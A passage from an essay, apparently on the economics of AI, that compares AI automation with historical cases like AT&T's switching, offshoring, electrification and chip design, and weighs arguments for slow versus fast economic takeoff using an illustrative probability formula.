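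AT&T's experience helps to predict which tasks a firm will automate last. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish tasks that stand alone from those on which many others depend. Few other tasks depend on detecting fraudulent card payments, so a bank can install a better model without changing the rest of its business. A senior nurse's work, by contrast, affects almost everything on a hospital ward. A task that AI can do easily can therefore still be hard to automate, just as connecting calls was hard for AT&T to automate even though machines could do it easily.

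Offshoring is the right comparison for AI that does whole jobs, subject to the reservations about copying and liability. The comparison is a reason to track how work changes within the exposed occupations, as well as how many people they employ. Employers may again use new technology to change how their existing staff work, at least until AI can do something a good remote colleague could not.

AI research fits none of these cases well. An AI laboratory resembles AT&T in making its own equipment and employing the people who understand it best. But AT&T had to keep millions of telephones working while it changed the system, and its customers had to learn to dial. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research without asking the public to change anything.

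### A technology that improves itself

Some earlier technologies contributed to their own improvement. Electric motors drove the tools that made electric motors, and for decades engineers have designed chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Chip design is the closest thing to a precedent for AI research, and it depended on that software, since nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. But this feedback never led to runaway improvement. People still had most of the ideas, chip makers needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace, and each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory.

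The same could happen to AI, but AI, unlike chip design software, might take over the researcher's whole job. If it did, the supply of researchers would grow with the supply of chips, and nothing similar happened in any of the four cases.

No general-purpose technology has ever caused growth to explode, and this is a common argument for slow takeoff. But people had to improve all of those technologies, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that could do the improving itself.

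People who expect a fast takeoff also can't point to a past case in which the loop worked, so they have to rely on models such as Cunningham and colleagues'. Whether that model shows acceleration depends on which plausible estimate is used for a single number.

A forecaster can keep the two kinds of evidence apart by writing

P = w × P_loop + (1 − w) × P_history

Here P is the probability of a rapid economic takeoff by some date, w is the probability that AI improves itself strongly enough to break with historical patterns, and P_loop and P_history are the probabilities of takeoff with and without this self-improvement. Suppose the historical cases justify a P_history of 2 percent, and P_loop is 50 percent. Then P is about 7 percent if w is 10 percent, and about 31 percent if w is 60 percent. If studying more cases like electrification halved or doubled P_history, P would change by less than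 2 percentage points.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how historians of technology and AI researchers can fail to address each other's arguments. The two groups disagree mostly about w, but the historical record is mostly evidence about P_history. Very high confidence in either direction requires a confident estimate of w, which nobody has the data to make.

History is relevant to P_loop because even with a self-improving AI, the owners of factories and power stations would have to decide whether to scrap working equipment. If AI had to work through existing firms, the delays in the factories Devine studied would still apply. If it could build and pay for new plants, the better comparison would be the manufacturers of the 1920s, who benefited quickly from electricity because they were building new plants anyway.
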